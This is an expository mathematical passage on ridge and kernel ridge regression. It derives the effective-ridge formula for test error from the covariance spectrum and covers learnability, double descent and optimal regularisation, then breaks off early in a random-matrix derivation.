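# Predicting the test error of ridge regression from the covariance spectrum

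## Ridge regression, kernels and test error

Ridge regression fits a linear model by choosing the weights that minimise the squared error on the training sample plus a penalty proportional to the squared length of the weight vector. Kernel ridge regression does the same after replacing each input with a list of nonlinear features, often an infinite one. Both have a closed-form solution, so computing the fit is routine linear algebra. Predicting the fit's error on new data is harder, particularly when there are about as many features as samples, or more. Many theoretical papers have nonetheless arrived at the same closed-form estimate of that error. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023), following earlier work, calls it the omniscient risk estimate because it depends on the true covariance of the features and the true target, neither of which a practitioner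 knows.

### The linear model and the ridge estimator

Suppose there are n training samples. Sample j consists of a feature vector x_j, which holds p numbers, and a label

y_j = x_j·β + ε_j,

where β is a fixed but unknown weight vector and ε_j is random noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent of the features. The samples are independent draws from one distribution, and the features have mean zero. Stack the feature vectors as the rows of an n×p matrix X and the labels in a vector y. The ridge estimator β̂ is the vector b that minimises

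(1/n)·‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖².

Setting the gradient to zero gives

β̂ = (Σ̂ + λI)^(-1) Xᵀy/n, with Σ̂ = XᵀX/n.

The sample covariance Σ̂ estimates the population covariance Σ = E[xxᵀ], which is a fixed property of the distribution.

When p exceeds n, Σ̂ has at least p − n eigenvalues equal to zero, and ordinary least squares has infinitely many solutions. Any positive λ makes the solution unique. As λ shrinks to zero, the ridge solution converges to the shortest least-squares solution, called the "ridgeless" solution, which in general fits every training label exactly. The case λ = 0 also matters in practice because gradient descent on the squared error ends at the same solution if it starts from zero (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019, *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*).

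Now take a fresh sample (x, y) from the same distribution. The expected squared error of the prediction x·β̂ is

E[(y − x·β̂)²] = σ² + (β̂ − β)ᵀ Σ (β̂ − β).

The left side is the test error. The last term on the right is the excess risk, the part that a better estimate of β could remove. Papers define test error differently, so their formulas may not be directly comparable. *Dimension free ridge regression* (Cheng and Montanari, 2024) uses the term for the excess risk alone, while *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (Misiakiewicz and Saeed, 2024) includes σ². Below, test error always includes σ².

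### The exact bias and variance

For a given set of training features, the excess risk has an exact expression. Substituting y = Xβ + ε into the closed form gives

β̂ − β = −λ(Σ̂ + λI)^(-1)β + (Σ̂ + λI)^(-1)Xᵀε/n.

The first term is the systematic error that the penalty causes, and the second is the error that the label noise causes. Averaging over the noise kills the cross term, and two pieces remain:

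bias = λ² βᵀ(Σ̂ + λI)^(-1) Σ (Σ̂ + λI)^(-1)β

variance = (σ²/n)·Tr[Σ Σ̂ (Σ̂ + λI)^(-2)]

These expressions are exact and assume nothing about the shape of the feature distribution. They involve Σ because the test point comes from the population, and Σ̂ because the fit used the sample. But Σ̂ is random, so the bias and variance change from one training set to another.

The obvious shortcut is to put Σ in place of Σ̂. Let s_i be the eigenvalues of Σ and u_i its unit eigenvectors, and define the target coefficients v_i = √s_i·(u_i·β). The squares v_i² add up to the variance of the target x·β. With the substitution, the matrices become diagonal in the same basis and the expressions collapse to sums:

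bias ≈ ∑_i v_i²·(λ/(s_i + λ))²

variance ≈ (σ²/n)·∑_i (s_i/(s_i + λ))²

This prediction needs only the covariance spectrum, the target coefficients, the noise level, the sample size n and the penalty. It is accurate when n is much larger than the dimension p, but can be badly wrong when the two are comparable.

### Why Σ̂ does not approach Σ

The simplest covariance is the identity, for which every s_i equals 1. For Gaussian data with this covariance, the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) plots the eigenvalues of the sample covariance from n = 1,000 samples with p = 500 features. Many eigenvalues lie well above 1 and many well below, so someone who saw only the plot might conclude that the data had a low-dimensional structure, although by construction they have none.

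The spread follows a known law. If n and p grow with their ratio p/n fixed at γ ≤ 1, the eigenvalues of Σ̂ fill the interval from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², with density

√((γ₊ − t)(t − γ₋)) / (2πγt)

at the point t, where γ₋ and γ₊ are the two ends of the interval. This is the Marčenko–Pastur law, which dates from 1967. For γ = 1/2 the interval runs from about 0.09 to 2.91. More data does not help so long as features keep pace with samples: at fixed γ the interval stays the same width and the eigenvalues only fill it more densely.

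Each entry of Σ̂, taken alone, is a good estimate. With 1,000 samples, the off-diagonal entries are typically about 0.03 in size where the true value is zero. But there are about 250,000 entries, and together their small errors shift the eigenvalues substantially. *Signal Processing in Large Systems* (2011) presents this as a paradox, in which the sample covariance converges entry by entry to the identity matrix even though half of its eigenvalues are zero. (This happens when p = 2n, since Σ̂ then has rank n.) There is no contradiction, because when a matrix grows, its entries can each converge to the true values without its eigenvalues converging to the true ones.

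The effect on the error is easy to calculate for least squares without a penalty. For Gaussian features with any covariance, Σ̂ = Σ^(1/2) W Σ^(1/2), where W is the sample covariance of features whose true covariance is the identity. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, therefore describe the sample covariance as the population covariance with multiplicative noise. At λ = 0 and p < n, the bias is zero and Σ cancels out of the variance, which leaves (σ²/n)·Tr[W^(-1)]. The shortcut of replacing Σ̂ with Σ sets W to the identity and predicts σ²p/n. The true limit, which Hastie and colleagues quote as a known result, is σ²γ/(1 − γ). At p = n/2, the shortcut gives 0.5σ², half the true value of σ². The eigenvalues of W average 1, but their reciprocals average 2 because the small eigenvalues have large reciprocals.

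At p = n the discrepancy is worse. Johnstone's *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* gives a typical sample with n = p = 10 and identity covariance, whose eigenvalues are .003, .036, .095, .16, .30, .51, .78, 1.12, 1.40 and 3.07. With these eigenvalues, the exact variance at λ = 0 is roughly 39σ², most of it from the smallest eigenvalue, while the shortcut predicts σ². A modest ridge of λ = 0.1 reduces the true variance to about 1.3σ² but adds bias. If β has equal components along the ten sample eigenvectors, the bias is about 0.2‖β‖², where the shortcut predicts 0.008‖β‖². The shortcut is therefore wrong about both terms, and its error in the bias is larger here. The fit behaves as if the penalty were much larger than the one the user chose.

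In the example with 500 features, the histogram of eigenvalues from one random draw already lies close to the Marčenko–Pastur curve. Σ̂ is far from Σ, but its eigenvalues are spread out in nearly the same way from draw to draw. As a result, in large problems, two training sets from the same distribution give nearly the same bias and variance. A formula in terms of Σ alone may therefore be possible, though it has to differ from the shortcut.

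### Kernels

A model that is linear in the raw inputs can represent only linear relationships. The usual remedy is a feature map ψ, a function that turns an input x into a vector of features ψ(x), with ridge regression on the features afterwards. Take a single number x and map it to ψ(x) = (1, √2·x, x²). A model linear in ψ(x) is a quadratic in x. The inner product of two such feature vectors is

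ψ(x)·ψ(x′) = 1 + 2xx′ + x²x′² = (1 + xx′)²,

and the right-hand side can be computed without writing the features down. A function k(x, x′) that equals an inner product of features in this way is a kernel. The Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) corresponds to infinitely many features, one proportional to x^m·exp(−x²/2) for each m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and yet evaluating it takes a single exponential.

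Ridge regression never needs more than these inner products. If the rows of X are now the feature vectors ψ(x_j), the algebraic identity

(XᵀX + nλI)^(-1)Xᵀ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)^(-1)

turns the ridge prediction at a point x into

f̂(x) = k_xᵀ(K + nλI)^(-1)y.

Here K = XXᵀ is the kernel matrix, the n×n table of values k(x_j, x_l) between training inputs, and k_x is the list of values k(x, x_j) between the new input and the training inputs. Computing with these values instead of the features is called the "kernel trick", and it keeps the largest matrix in the computation n×n even when p is infinite.

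For analysis it pays to go back to features and choose them well. Mercer's theorem provides the choice. Under mild conditions, a kernel has an expansion

k(x, x′) = ∑_i s_i φ_i(x)φ_i(x′),

in which the eigenfunctions φ_i are orthonormal under the distribution of the inputs: the average of φ_i(x)φ_l(x) is 1 if i = l and 0 otherwise. Each satisfies E[k(x, x′)φ_i(x′)] = s_i φ_i(x), with the average taken over x′. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, describe the expansion more plainly. Map the whole data distribution into feature space and find its principal components there. The kernel eigenvalue s_i is the size of the distribution along the i-th principal direction, and φ_i(x) is the projection of ψ(x) onto that direction, rescaled to have mean square 1.

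The eigenvalues depend on the data as well as on the kernel. For the quadratic kernel above with x standard normal, they are 2 + √2, 2 and 2 − √2, or about 3.41, 2 and 0.59. If x is instead 1 or −1 with equal probability, they are 2, 2 and 0, because x² is then always 1 and duplicates the constant feature.

Kernel ridge regression is linear ridge regression with p features, where the i-th feature is √s_i·φ_i(x) and p may be infinite. The matrix Σ is then diagonal with entries s_i, and the exact bias and variance carry over unchanged. For kernels, Σ means E[ψ(x)ψ(x)ᵀ] without subtracting the mean, so the kernel can have a constant feature. A target function f(x) = ∑_i v_i φ_i(x) has weights v_i/√s_i on these features, and the v_i² add up to its mean square. If the s_i fall faster than the v_i², the squared weights can have an infinite sum even for an ordinary target. Results are therefore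 safer to state in terms of the v_i, which have a finite sum of squares for any target of finite variance.

Theorems on linear ridge regression commonly assume that the features are linear mixtures of independent random variables. Kernel features do not have this structure. In the quadratic example, all three features are functions of the same number x.

Machine-learning researchers came to the problem largely through neural networks. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) proved that gradient descent on a network follows a kernel, and that this kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proved that a sufficiently wide network of a standard type, fully trained on squared error, makes essentially the same predictions as regression with that kernel.

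### Notation

Throughout, λ multiplies the squared length of the weights in an objective whose error term has a factor of 1/n. Several papers omit that factor, so their ridge is nλ. For example, *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) adds a ridge δ directly to the kernel matrix, so λ = δ/n. The difference matters when n varies, because holding λ fixed while n grows is a different experiment from holding nλ fixed. The main correspondences follow.

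| Quantity | Symbol here | Cheng and Montanari | Misiakiewicz and Saeed | Simon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of Σ | s_i | σ_i | ξ_j | λ_i |
| Ridge, in their symbols | λ | λ | λ/n | δ/n |
| Noise variance | σ² | τ² | σ_ε² | ε² |

### Four kinds of limit

Most theorems about the error hold in some limit of large problems, and the literature uses four.

In classical statistics p stays fixed while n grows. Σ̂ then converges to Σ, and the shortcut becomes exact in the limit.

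In the proportional regime, n and p grow together with p/n tending to a constant γ. Σ̂ does not converge to Σ, and the excess risk usually converges to a positive value. Random matrix theory was developed for this regime, but Cheng and Montanari find the regime somewhat unnatural for statistics because the data distribution has to change whenever n grows.

The polynomial regime, in which n grows as a power of the input dimension d, suits kernels on high-dimensional inputs. Powers of d are the natural scale because the number of distinct monomials of a given degree grows as a power of d. With d = 100 there are 100 monomials of degree one, 5,050 of degree two and 171,700 of degree three, so 1,000 samples are plenty for the linear part of a target but far too few for a general quadratic. Features whose degree is too high to learn from n samples still affect the fit. *Generalization error of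 random features and kernel methods* (2021) showed that, for these kernels, such features contribute approximately a multiple of the identity to the kernel matrix, so they act as extra ridge. In the convention used here, they raise λ by 1/n times the sum of their eigenvalues.

Finally, one can fix a distribution with infinitely many features, whose covariance eigenvalues have a finite sum, and let only n grow. This is how a statistician would normally think of collecting more data. The excess risk can now fall to zero, and the main question is how fast. A formula guaranteed only to within a small additive error is of little use here, because the error may exceed the risk itself. Cheng and Montanari therefore sought approximations accurate to within a small percentage of the risk.

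The values of n and p in a real dataset don't determine which asymptotic limit to use. Cheng and Montanari give the example of n = 1,000 and p = 50, which could be treated as a fixed p, as a fixed ratio p/n, or as p growing like a fractional power of n. For least squares without a penalty, the choice makes little difference at that size, since the fixed-p limit gives 0.05σ² and the fixed-ratio limit about 0.053σ². With 900 features instead of 50, the two limits give 0.9σ² and 9σ².

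## The formula and how to compute it

The formula corrects the shortcut in two ways. It puts a larger penalty κ, the effective ridge, in place of λ, and it then divides both the bias and the variance by a number between 0 and 1. Written for the test error as a whole, it is

test error ≈ [∑_i (1 − L_i)² v_i² + σ²] / (1 − df2/n).

Here L_i = s_i/(s_i + κ) is the learnability of component i, the fraction of that component of the target that the fitted model recovers on average. df2 is the sum of L_i² over all components.

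### The recipe

The inputs are the eigenvalues s_i, the target coefficients v_i, the noise level σ², the sample size n and the ridge λ. The calculation has four steps.

1. Find the positive κ that solves κ = λ + (κ/n)·∑_i s_i/(s_i + κ).
2. Compute L_i = s_i/(s_i + κ) for every component.
3. Add up df1 = ∑_i L_i and df2 = ∑_i L_i². The first sum is a check on step 1, because df1 must equal n(1 − λ/κ).
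4. Insert L_i and df2 into the formula.

To separate bias from variance, write σ²/(1 − df2/n) as σ² + σ²·df2/(n − df2). Subtracting σ² from the test error then leaves

bias ≈ ∑_i (1 − L_i)² v_i² / (1 − df2/n)

variance ≈ σ²·df2/(n − df2).

These expressions approximate the exact bias and variance of the previous section, which average over the label noise with the training features held fixed. Cheng and Montanari state the result in this form, as do Misiakiewicz and Saeed. The denominator is positive whenever κ is positive, because then df2 < df1 ≤ n.

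We can check the formula on Johnstone's sample of ten eigenvalues, where n = p = 10 and the covariance is the identity. With λ = 0.1, the effective ridge is about 0.37, and the formula gives a variance of about 1.14σ² and a bias of about 0.16‖β‖². The exact values for that sample are 1.3σ² and 0.2‖β‖². Both predictions are much closer to these than the shortcut's were, even though the sample is small.

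### Solving for κ

Step 1 is the only one that needs more than arithmetic. Multiplying the equation by n/κ turns it into

nλ/κ + ∑_i s_i/(s_i + κ) = n.

The left side decreases as κ grows, so the equation has at most one solution. It always has one when λ is positive. When λ = 0, it has a positive solution only if more than n eigenvalues are nonzero. If fewer than n are nonzero, κ is 0, every component with a nonzero eigenvalue has learnability 1, and the variance becomes σ²p/(n − p), which matches the known limit for least squares.

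The solution κ lies between λ and λ + (1/n)·∑_i s_i, so bisection on that interval will find it. Simon and colleagues give a tighter upper limit for spectra with a few large eigenvalues: for any ℓ below n, κ is at most (nλ + the sum of all eigenvalues after the ℓ-th)/(n − ℓ). Another method is to start at the upper end of the interval and repeatedly substitute the current κ into the right side of the equation in step 1. The derivative of that right side with respect to κ is df2/n, so near the solution each pass multiplies the error by about that factor. The iteration is quick when df2/n is small and very slow when it is close to 1, where bisection or Newton's method is better.

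For example, suppose 10 eigenvalues equal 1 and 1,000 equal 0.01, with n = 100 and no ridge. The upper limit on κ is 20/100 = 0.2. Starting from 0.2, the iteration gives 0.112, 0.102 and 0.1003, and the exact solution is κ = 0.1. The large components have learnability 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and the small ones 0.01/0.11, or about 0.09. The learnabilities add up to n = 100, as required, and df2 is about 16.5, so the denominator is about 0.83.

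If the target has variance 1 and lies entirely in the ten large components, the predicted bias is about 0.0099 and the predicted variance is about 0.2σ². The excess risk is therefore small, even though the model fits every noisy training label exactly because λ = 0. The shortcut predicts zero bias and a variance of 10.1σ². If the target lay entirely in the thousand small components instead, the predicted bias would be 0.99, barely better than always predicting zero.

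Eigenvalues far below κ each contribute nearly s_i/κ to the sum, so they act as extra ridge, like the high-degree features of the previous section. Here they add 10/100 = 0.1 to the ridge, which is nearly all of κ. For a kernel with infinitely many eigenvalues, one can truncate the sum by dropping the tiny eigenvalues and adding their total, divided by n, to the ridge.

### Learned and unlearned components

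The learnability of a component depends only on the ratio of its eigenvalue s_i to κ. It is 0.5 when s_i = κ, 0.91 when s_i is ten times κ, 0.99 at a hundred times κ, and 0.09 at a tenth of κ. Plotted against the logarithm of the eigenvalue, learnability follows the same S-shaped curve for every kernel and dataset, and changing κ only shifts the curve sideways. Simon and colleagues point out that the same curve gives the probability that a particle occupies a state of given energy in a free Fermi gas, with −ln s_i as the energy and −ln κ as the chemical potential.

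As n grows, κ falls and the curve moves towards smaller eigenvalues. With no ridge, each additional sample raises the total learnability by one unit, divided among the components in proportion to L_i(1 − L_i). Most of it therefore goes to components that are about half learned. Components with learnability near 1 have little left to gain, and those near 0 gain little until κ falls to about the size of their eigenvalues.

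The order in which components become learnable also determines which targets are easy to learn. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) compares targets by their cumulative power, the share of the target's variance in the first k components, counted from the largest eigenvalue down. If two targets have the same variance and one has higher cumulative power at every k, the formula gives that target lower error at every sample size, because the weights (1 − L_i)² in the numerator increase as the eigenvalues decrease.

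### The denominator

The numerator describes a model that recovers the fraction L_i of each component on every training set. Actual fitted coefficients vary from one training set to the next. In the theory of Simon and colleagues, the fitted coefficient of component i has mean L_i·v_i and variance L_i²·E/n, where E is the test error itself. Adding these variances to the numerator gives

E = ∑_i (1 − L_i)² v_i² + σ² + (df2/n)·E,

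and solving for E gives the formula. So the denominator comes from a feedback. During fitting, the part of the target that the model has not learned acts just like label noise. Both disturb the coefficients, the disturbed coefficients add to the test error, and the denominator sums up the total effect. This is why it multiplies everything in the numerator, σ² included.

The amplification factor 1/(1 − df2/n) has another meaning: it is the derivative of κ with respect to λ. It is large where a slight increase in the ridge would greatly increase the effective ridge. To see when this happens, use the equation for κ to rewrite the denominator as

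1 − df2/n = λ/κ + (1/n)·∑_i L_i(1 − L_i).

Both terms on the right are nonnegative, so their sum is small only if the ridge is negligible and nearly every learnability is close to 0 or 1. The learnabilities then add up to about n, so the model has learned n components almost completely and the rest hardly at all. Simon and colleagues call the kernel overconfident in this case. It occurs when the eigenvalues drop sharply right after the n-th. If learnability is instead spread over many partly learned components, as in the example with 1,010 eigenvalues, the denominator is well above zero even without a ridge.

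Papers that average over whole training sets, rather than only over the label noise, split the error into bias and variance differently. Canatar and colleagues define bias as the error of the average fitted function, ∑_i (1 − L_i)² v_i² with no denominator, and count everything else as variance. Their bias can only fall as n grows, so they attribute every rise in the error curve to variance. Their definition moves the error due to the random choice of training inputs from bias to variance, but leaves the excess risk unchanged.

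### A fixed budget of learnability

Simon and colleagues proved that when λ = 0, the learnabilities add up to exactly n for every individual training set, so this result is not just a by-product of the equation for κ.

Let f be a function with mean square 1, and let f̂ be the function the model fits to the noise-free labels f(x_j). The learnability of f on this training set is the average of f(x)·f̂(x) over new inputs. It is 0 if the model has learned nothing of f and 1 if it has learned f perfectly. If the kernel matrix is invertible, the learnabilities of a complete set of orthonormal functions add up to exactly n at λ = 0 and to less than n at any positive λ.

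The proof takes a few lines. Let Φ be the table of values φ_i(x_j), with one row for each eigenfunction and one column for each sample, and let S be the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. The kernel matrix is K = ΦᵀSΦ. The fitted coefficients depend linearly on the true ones, v̂ = Tv, with

T = SΦ(K + nλI)^(-1)Φᵀ.

The learnability of the i-th eigenfunction is the diagonal entry T_ii, so the total learnability is the trace of T. Moving SΦ to the other end of the product leaves the trace unchanged and gives Tr[K(K + nλI)^(-1)]. At λ = 0 this is the trace of the n×n identity matrix, which is n. A positive λ makes every eigenvalue of K(K + nλI)^(-1) smaller than 1, so the total is less than n. The total does not depend on the choice of basis because a trace is the same in every orthonormal basis.

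In a small experiment, the same team placed ten points on a circle, trained on n of them, and used each of the ten eigenfunctions in turn as the target. The learnabilities summed to n exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide neural networks trained by gradient descent.

A kernel that raises the learnability of some functions must therefore lower that of others. Low learnability means high error, because the expected test error for f is at least (1 − learnability)². The parity function, for example, takes a list of d signs as input, and its value depends on whether the number of plus signs is even or odd. For the kernels of fully connected networks and odd d, parity's learnability is no higher than that of 2^(d−1) − 1 other eigenfunctions, so it is at most n/2^(d−1) with n samples. With d = 21, halving the error takes at least about 307,000 samples.

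### From the conservation law to the formula

Simon and colleagues use the conservation law to derive the formula with little more than linear algebra. They acknowledge that several steps are not rigorous.

The derivation first sets the ridge and the noise to zero, to be restored later. Its main assumption is Gaussian universality, under which the entries in each column of Φ are replaced with independent standard Gaussian variables, even though they are all functions of the same input. The derivation does not justify this replacement, which rests instead on agreement with experiments.

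Once Φ is Gaussian, flipping the sign of one of its rows does not change its distribution, and it follows that the average of T has no off-diagonal entries. For the diagonal entries, an exact matrix identity separates component i from the others:

T_ii = s_i/(s_i + κ_i), with κ_i = 1/(φ_iᵀ K_(i)^(-1) φ_i).

Here φ_i is the i-th row of Φ, written as a column, and K_(i) is the kernel matrix without component i. The number κ_i is random and differs from one component to another, but two more non-rigorous steps replace it with a single constant. First, κ_i should barely fluctuate in large problems, since quantities such as test error barely fluctuate there. Second, adding or removing one component out of very many should hardly matter. Adding one and removing another turns κ_i into κ_j, so all the κ_i should be nearly equal to a common κ.

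The conservation law then determines the constant κ, because the sum of s_i/(s_i + κ) must equal n. Other derivations need more advanced mathematics at this step.

The test error also depends on the fluctuations of T, which the authors obtain by differentiation. Write T = SZ, so that Z is symmetric and has average 1/(s_i + κ) on the diagonal. Differentiating Z_ii with respect to s_j gives −Z_ij². The average of Z_ij² is therefore minus the derivative of 1/(s_i + κ) with respect to s_j, which involves the derivative of κ. From the constraint on κ, that derivative is

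∂κ/∂s_j = (1 − L_j)²/(n − df2).

If the target is the j-th eigenfunction, summing the squared errors in all components gives (1 − L_j)² + df2·∂κ/∂s_j, which equals (1 − L_j)²/(1 − df2/n), the formula for a single component without noise. According to the paper, this step needs no new approximation, but it does differentiate an approximate equation. Two functions can be close while their derivatives are not, so a proof would also have to control the derivatives.

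Finally, they restore the ridge and the noise. To restore the ridge, they raise each of M eigenvalues by nλ/M, with M very large. This adds approximately nλ times the identity to the kernel matrix, as a ridge does, and puts the term nλ/κ into the equation for κ. To restore the noise, they give the target an extra component of squared size σ² whose eigenvalue is zero. The model can never learn this component, so σ² is added to the numerator in full. Derivations from random matrix theory and statistical mechanics give the same formula, and later work proved it under various conditions on the features.

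### Equal eigenvalues and double descent

With identity covariance, every eigenvalue is 1 and all components have the same learnability L = 1/(1 + κ). Let γ = p/n and r² = ‖β‖². The equation for κ becomes quadratic, with the solution

κ = ½·[λ + γ − 1 + √((λ + γ − 1)² + 4λ)],

and the test error is [r²(1 − L)² + σ²]/(1 − γL²).

Suppose r² = 1, σ² = 0.25, and there are twice as many features as samples. As λ goes to zero, κ goes to 1 and L to 0.5. The numerator is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and the denominator is 0.5, so the test error is 1 and the excess risk is 0.75. If bias and variance are defined by averaging over label noise only, the excess risk consists of 0.5 bias and 0.25 variance. Under the definition of Canatar and colleagues, the bias is 0.25 and the variance is 0.5.

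For general γ, the limit λ → 0 gives κ = 0 if γ < 1 and κ = γ − 1 if γ > 1. For γ < 1 the excess risk is then the least-squares limit from the previous section, σ²γ/(1 − γ). For γ > 1 it is the limit that Hastie and colleagues proved:

excess risk = r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1).

Both expressions grow without bound as γ approaches 1. The table covers a problem with 1,000 features at increasing sample sizes. The second-to-last column gives the λ that minimises the predicted error, and the last column uses that λ.

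| Samples n | p/n | Excess risk, λ → 0 | Excess risk, λ = 0.01 | Best λ | Excess risk, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 1 | 0.809 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.750 | 0.741 | 0.5 | 0.640 |
| 900 | 1.11 | 2.35 | 1.12 | 0.278 | 0.431 |
| 1,000 | 1 | unbounded | 1.18 | 0.25 | 0.390 |
| 1,100 | 0.91 | 2.50 | 1.01 | 0.227 | 0.355 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.125 | 0.175 |

Without a ridge, the error falls as samples are added until n = 500, rises to a peak at n = p = 1,000, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. From 750 to 1,250 samples, the ridgeless fit does no better than a model that always predicts zero, whose excess risk is 1.

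The denominator, 1 − df2/n, explains the peak. At n = p without a ridge, the learnabilities sum to n, so every component has learnability 1. The target is then fully learned, but the denominator is zero and the noise is amplified without limit. With fewer samples than features, the learnabilities are below 1, which adds some bias but keeps the denominator positive. With more samples than features, df2 stays at p as n grows, so the denominator increases.

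A small ridge limits the peak but does not remove it. At n = p and λ = 0.01, κ is about 0.105, or about ten times λ. The denominator is 0.18 and the excess risk is about 1.18, of which 1.13 is variance. For small λ at n = p, κ is close to √λ and the denominator is close to 2√λ, so reducing λ by a factor of 100 makes the peak about ten times as high. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.25 increases the denominator to 0.63. The bias rises from 0.05 to 0.24, but the variance falls from 1.13 to 0.15, so the excess risk falls to 0.39.

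The error in the last column of the table falls with every increase in n. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) proved that, for certain linear models with identity covariance and the best ridge penalty, test error improves steadily as either the sample or the model grows, even at finite sizes. For Gaussian features with other covariances, the paper conjectured that test error improves steadily with sample size, but did not prove it.

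The formula satisfies the conjecture for every spectrum and target. Choosing λ amounts to choosing κ, and the allowed values of κ are those for which df1 is at most n. At a fixed κ, the numerator and df2 do not depend on n, so a larger n increases the denominator and lowers the predicted error. A larger n also allows smaller values of κ without ruling out any that were allowed before. The lowest predicted error therefore cannot rise with n. The conjecture concerns the true error in finite problems, so this does not prove it, but any violation would have to come from the difference between the predicted and true errors.

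Not every rise in a learning curve is double descent. In the example with 10 large and 1,000 small eigenvalues, let the target lie in the small components and let there be no noise. With no data at all, the error is 1. With 10 samples and no ridge, the formula gives 1.16, and with 100 samples 0.99. Simon and colleagues derived the general condition: if nλ stays fixed, the error for component i rises with the very first samples when

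s_i < ∑_j s_j² / (2(∑_j s_j + nλ)).

In the example, the right side is about 0.25, far above 0.01. The first few samples of such a target look like samples of an easier function, and the model fits that function instead. Unlike a double-descent peak, this can happen with any spectrum, however smooth, if the target's eigenvalue is small enough.

### Where the best ridge comes from

For identity covariance, Hastie and colleagues showed that the best ridge is λ = σ²γ/r². The formula gives this quickly. Setting the derivative of [r²(1 − L)² + σ²]/(1 − γL²) with respect to L to zero and simplifying leaves

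r²(1 − L)(1 − γL) = σ²γL.

The equation for κ gives λ = κ(1 − γL), and κ = (1 − L)/L. The left side is therefore r²λL, and dividing by r²L gives the result. At the best λ, the test error simplifies to r²κ/γ. With p/n = 2, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the best λ is 0.5, κ is about 1.78, and the test error is 0.89, for an excess risk of 0.640. The minimum is shallow. At λ = 2/3, where κ is exactly 2, the excess risk is 0.643.

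A Bayesian argument gives the same λ. Suppose the weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance r²/p, and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². The posterior mean of the weights is then the ridge estimate with nλ = σ²p/r², and no other estimator has a lower error on average over such weights. This λ is the ratio of the noise variance to the variance of a single weight, divided by n. The argument does not use the covariance of the features, so the same λ is best for any Σ as long as the weights have no preferred direction.

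When the weights do have a preferred direction, the best ridge can be much smaller. With the target again in the ten large components and n = 100, a ridge that raises κ from 0.1 to 0.15 lowers the predicted excess risk from 0.059 to 0.052 at σ² = 0.25. At σ² = 0.01, any positive ridge increases the predicted excess risk, because the thousand small eigenvalues already supply more regularisation than is optimal. Hastie and colleagues found the same effect in a model whose many features are all noisy measurements of a few hidden variables. The best λ was zero when there were far more features than samples, even though the labels were noisy.

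### Converting between papers

Statisticians working on linear regression and physicists working on kernels found the formula largely unaware of each other, according to Simon and colleagues, so their notation differs. The next table gives λ, κ and v_i² in each paper's notation.

| Paper | λ | κ | v_i² | Error that the formula gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hastie and colleagues | λ | λ/(1 − γ + γλm(−λ)) | s_i⟨β, v_i⟩² | excess risk |
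| Canatar and colleagues | λ/P | κ/P | η_ρ·w̄_ρ² | excess risk |
| Simon and colleagues | δ/n | κ | v_i² | test error |
| Cheng and Montanari | λ | λ_⋆ | σ_i⟨β, u_i⟩² | excess risk |
| Misiakiewicz and Saeed | λ/n | λ_* | β_{*,i}² | test error |

In the row for Hastie and colleagues, v_i is an eigenvector of Σ, not a target coefficient, and m(−λ) is the limit of the average of 1/(ŝ + λ) over the eigenvalues ŝ of the sample covariance. For ridgeless regression with p > n, they use a constant c_0 instead, and κ = 1/(c_0γ). For identity covariance, their text gives c_0 = γ(γ − 1), a misprint for 1/(γ(γ − 1)). The corrected value gives κ = γ − 1, as above.

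Canatar and colleagues write P for the sample size. In the equal-eigenvalue case, they set each eigenvalue to 1/N, where N is the number of features, so the eigenvalues sum to 1. Dividing both their κ and λ by P/N makes their closed-form solution comparable with the identity-covariance results here.

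## Deriving the formula with random matrix theory

The derivation from the conservation law assumed without proof that one effective ridge κ serves every component. Random matrix theory finds the same κ by studying a matrix that already appears in the exact bias and variance, the resolvent

Q = (Σ̂ + λI)^(-1).

Q is random because Σ̂ depends on the training sample. In large problems, however, λQ can stand in many calculations for a matrix that is not random:

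λ(Σ̂ + λI)^(-1) ≈ κ(Σ + κI)^(-1).

The right-hand side is a deterministic equivalent of the left. It replaces the sample covariance Σ̂ with the population covariance Σ and also changes λ to κ, which simply substituting Σ for Σ̂ would not do. Taking one derivative of this approximation for the bias and another for the variance gives the whole formula.

### The Marčenko–Pastur law and the Stieltjes transform

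The Marčenko–Pastur law given earlier describes the eigenvalues of Σ̂ when the true covariance is the identity and p/n = γ ≤ 1. When γ exceeds 1, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues are zero, and the rest are spread over the same interval, from γ₋ = (1 − √γ)² to γ₊ = (1 + √γ)², with the same density. At γ = 2, half of the eigenvalues are zero and the other half lie between about 0.17 and 5.83.

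At γ = 1, the lower end of the interval reaches zero, and the density near zero grows like 1/(π√t). Atanasov and colleagues identify the lack of a gap between the interval and zero as the key effect behind double descent.

The Stieltjes transform packs all the eigenvalues ŝ_i of Σ̂ into one function of a complex number z:

m(z) = (1/p)·∑_i 1/(ŝ_i − z).

At z = −λ, m(z) equals Tr(Q)/p, so its values at negative z describe ridge regression, while its values near the positive axis describe the eigenvalues. If z = t + iε with ε small and positive, the imaginary part of 1/(ŝ_i − z) is ε/((ŝ_i − t)² + ε²). As a function of t, this is a bump of width about ε and area π, centred on ŝ_i. The imaginary part of m, divided by π, is therefore a blurred histogram of the eigenvalues. It tends to their density if p goes to infinity first and ε then goes to zero.

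The transform is analytic away from the eigenvalues, so its values on the negative axis determine it everywhere else. A formula for Tr(Q)/p that holds at every positive λ therefore determines the distribution of sample eigenvalues.

### Removing one sample at a time

Multiplying out Q(Σ̂ + λI) = I and writing Σ̂ as a sum over samples gives

λQ = I − (1/n)·∑_j Q x_j x_jᵀ.

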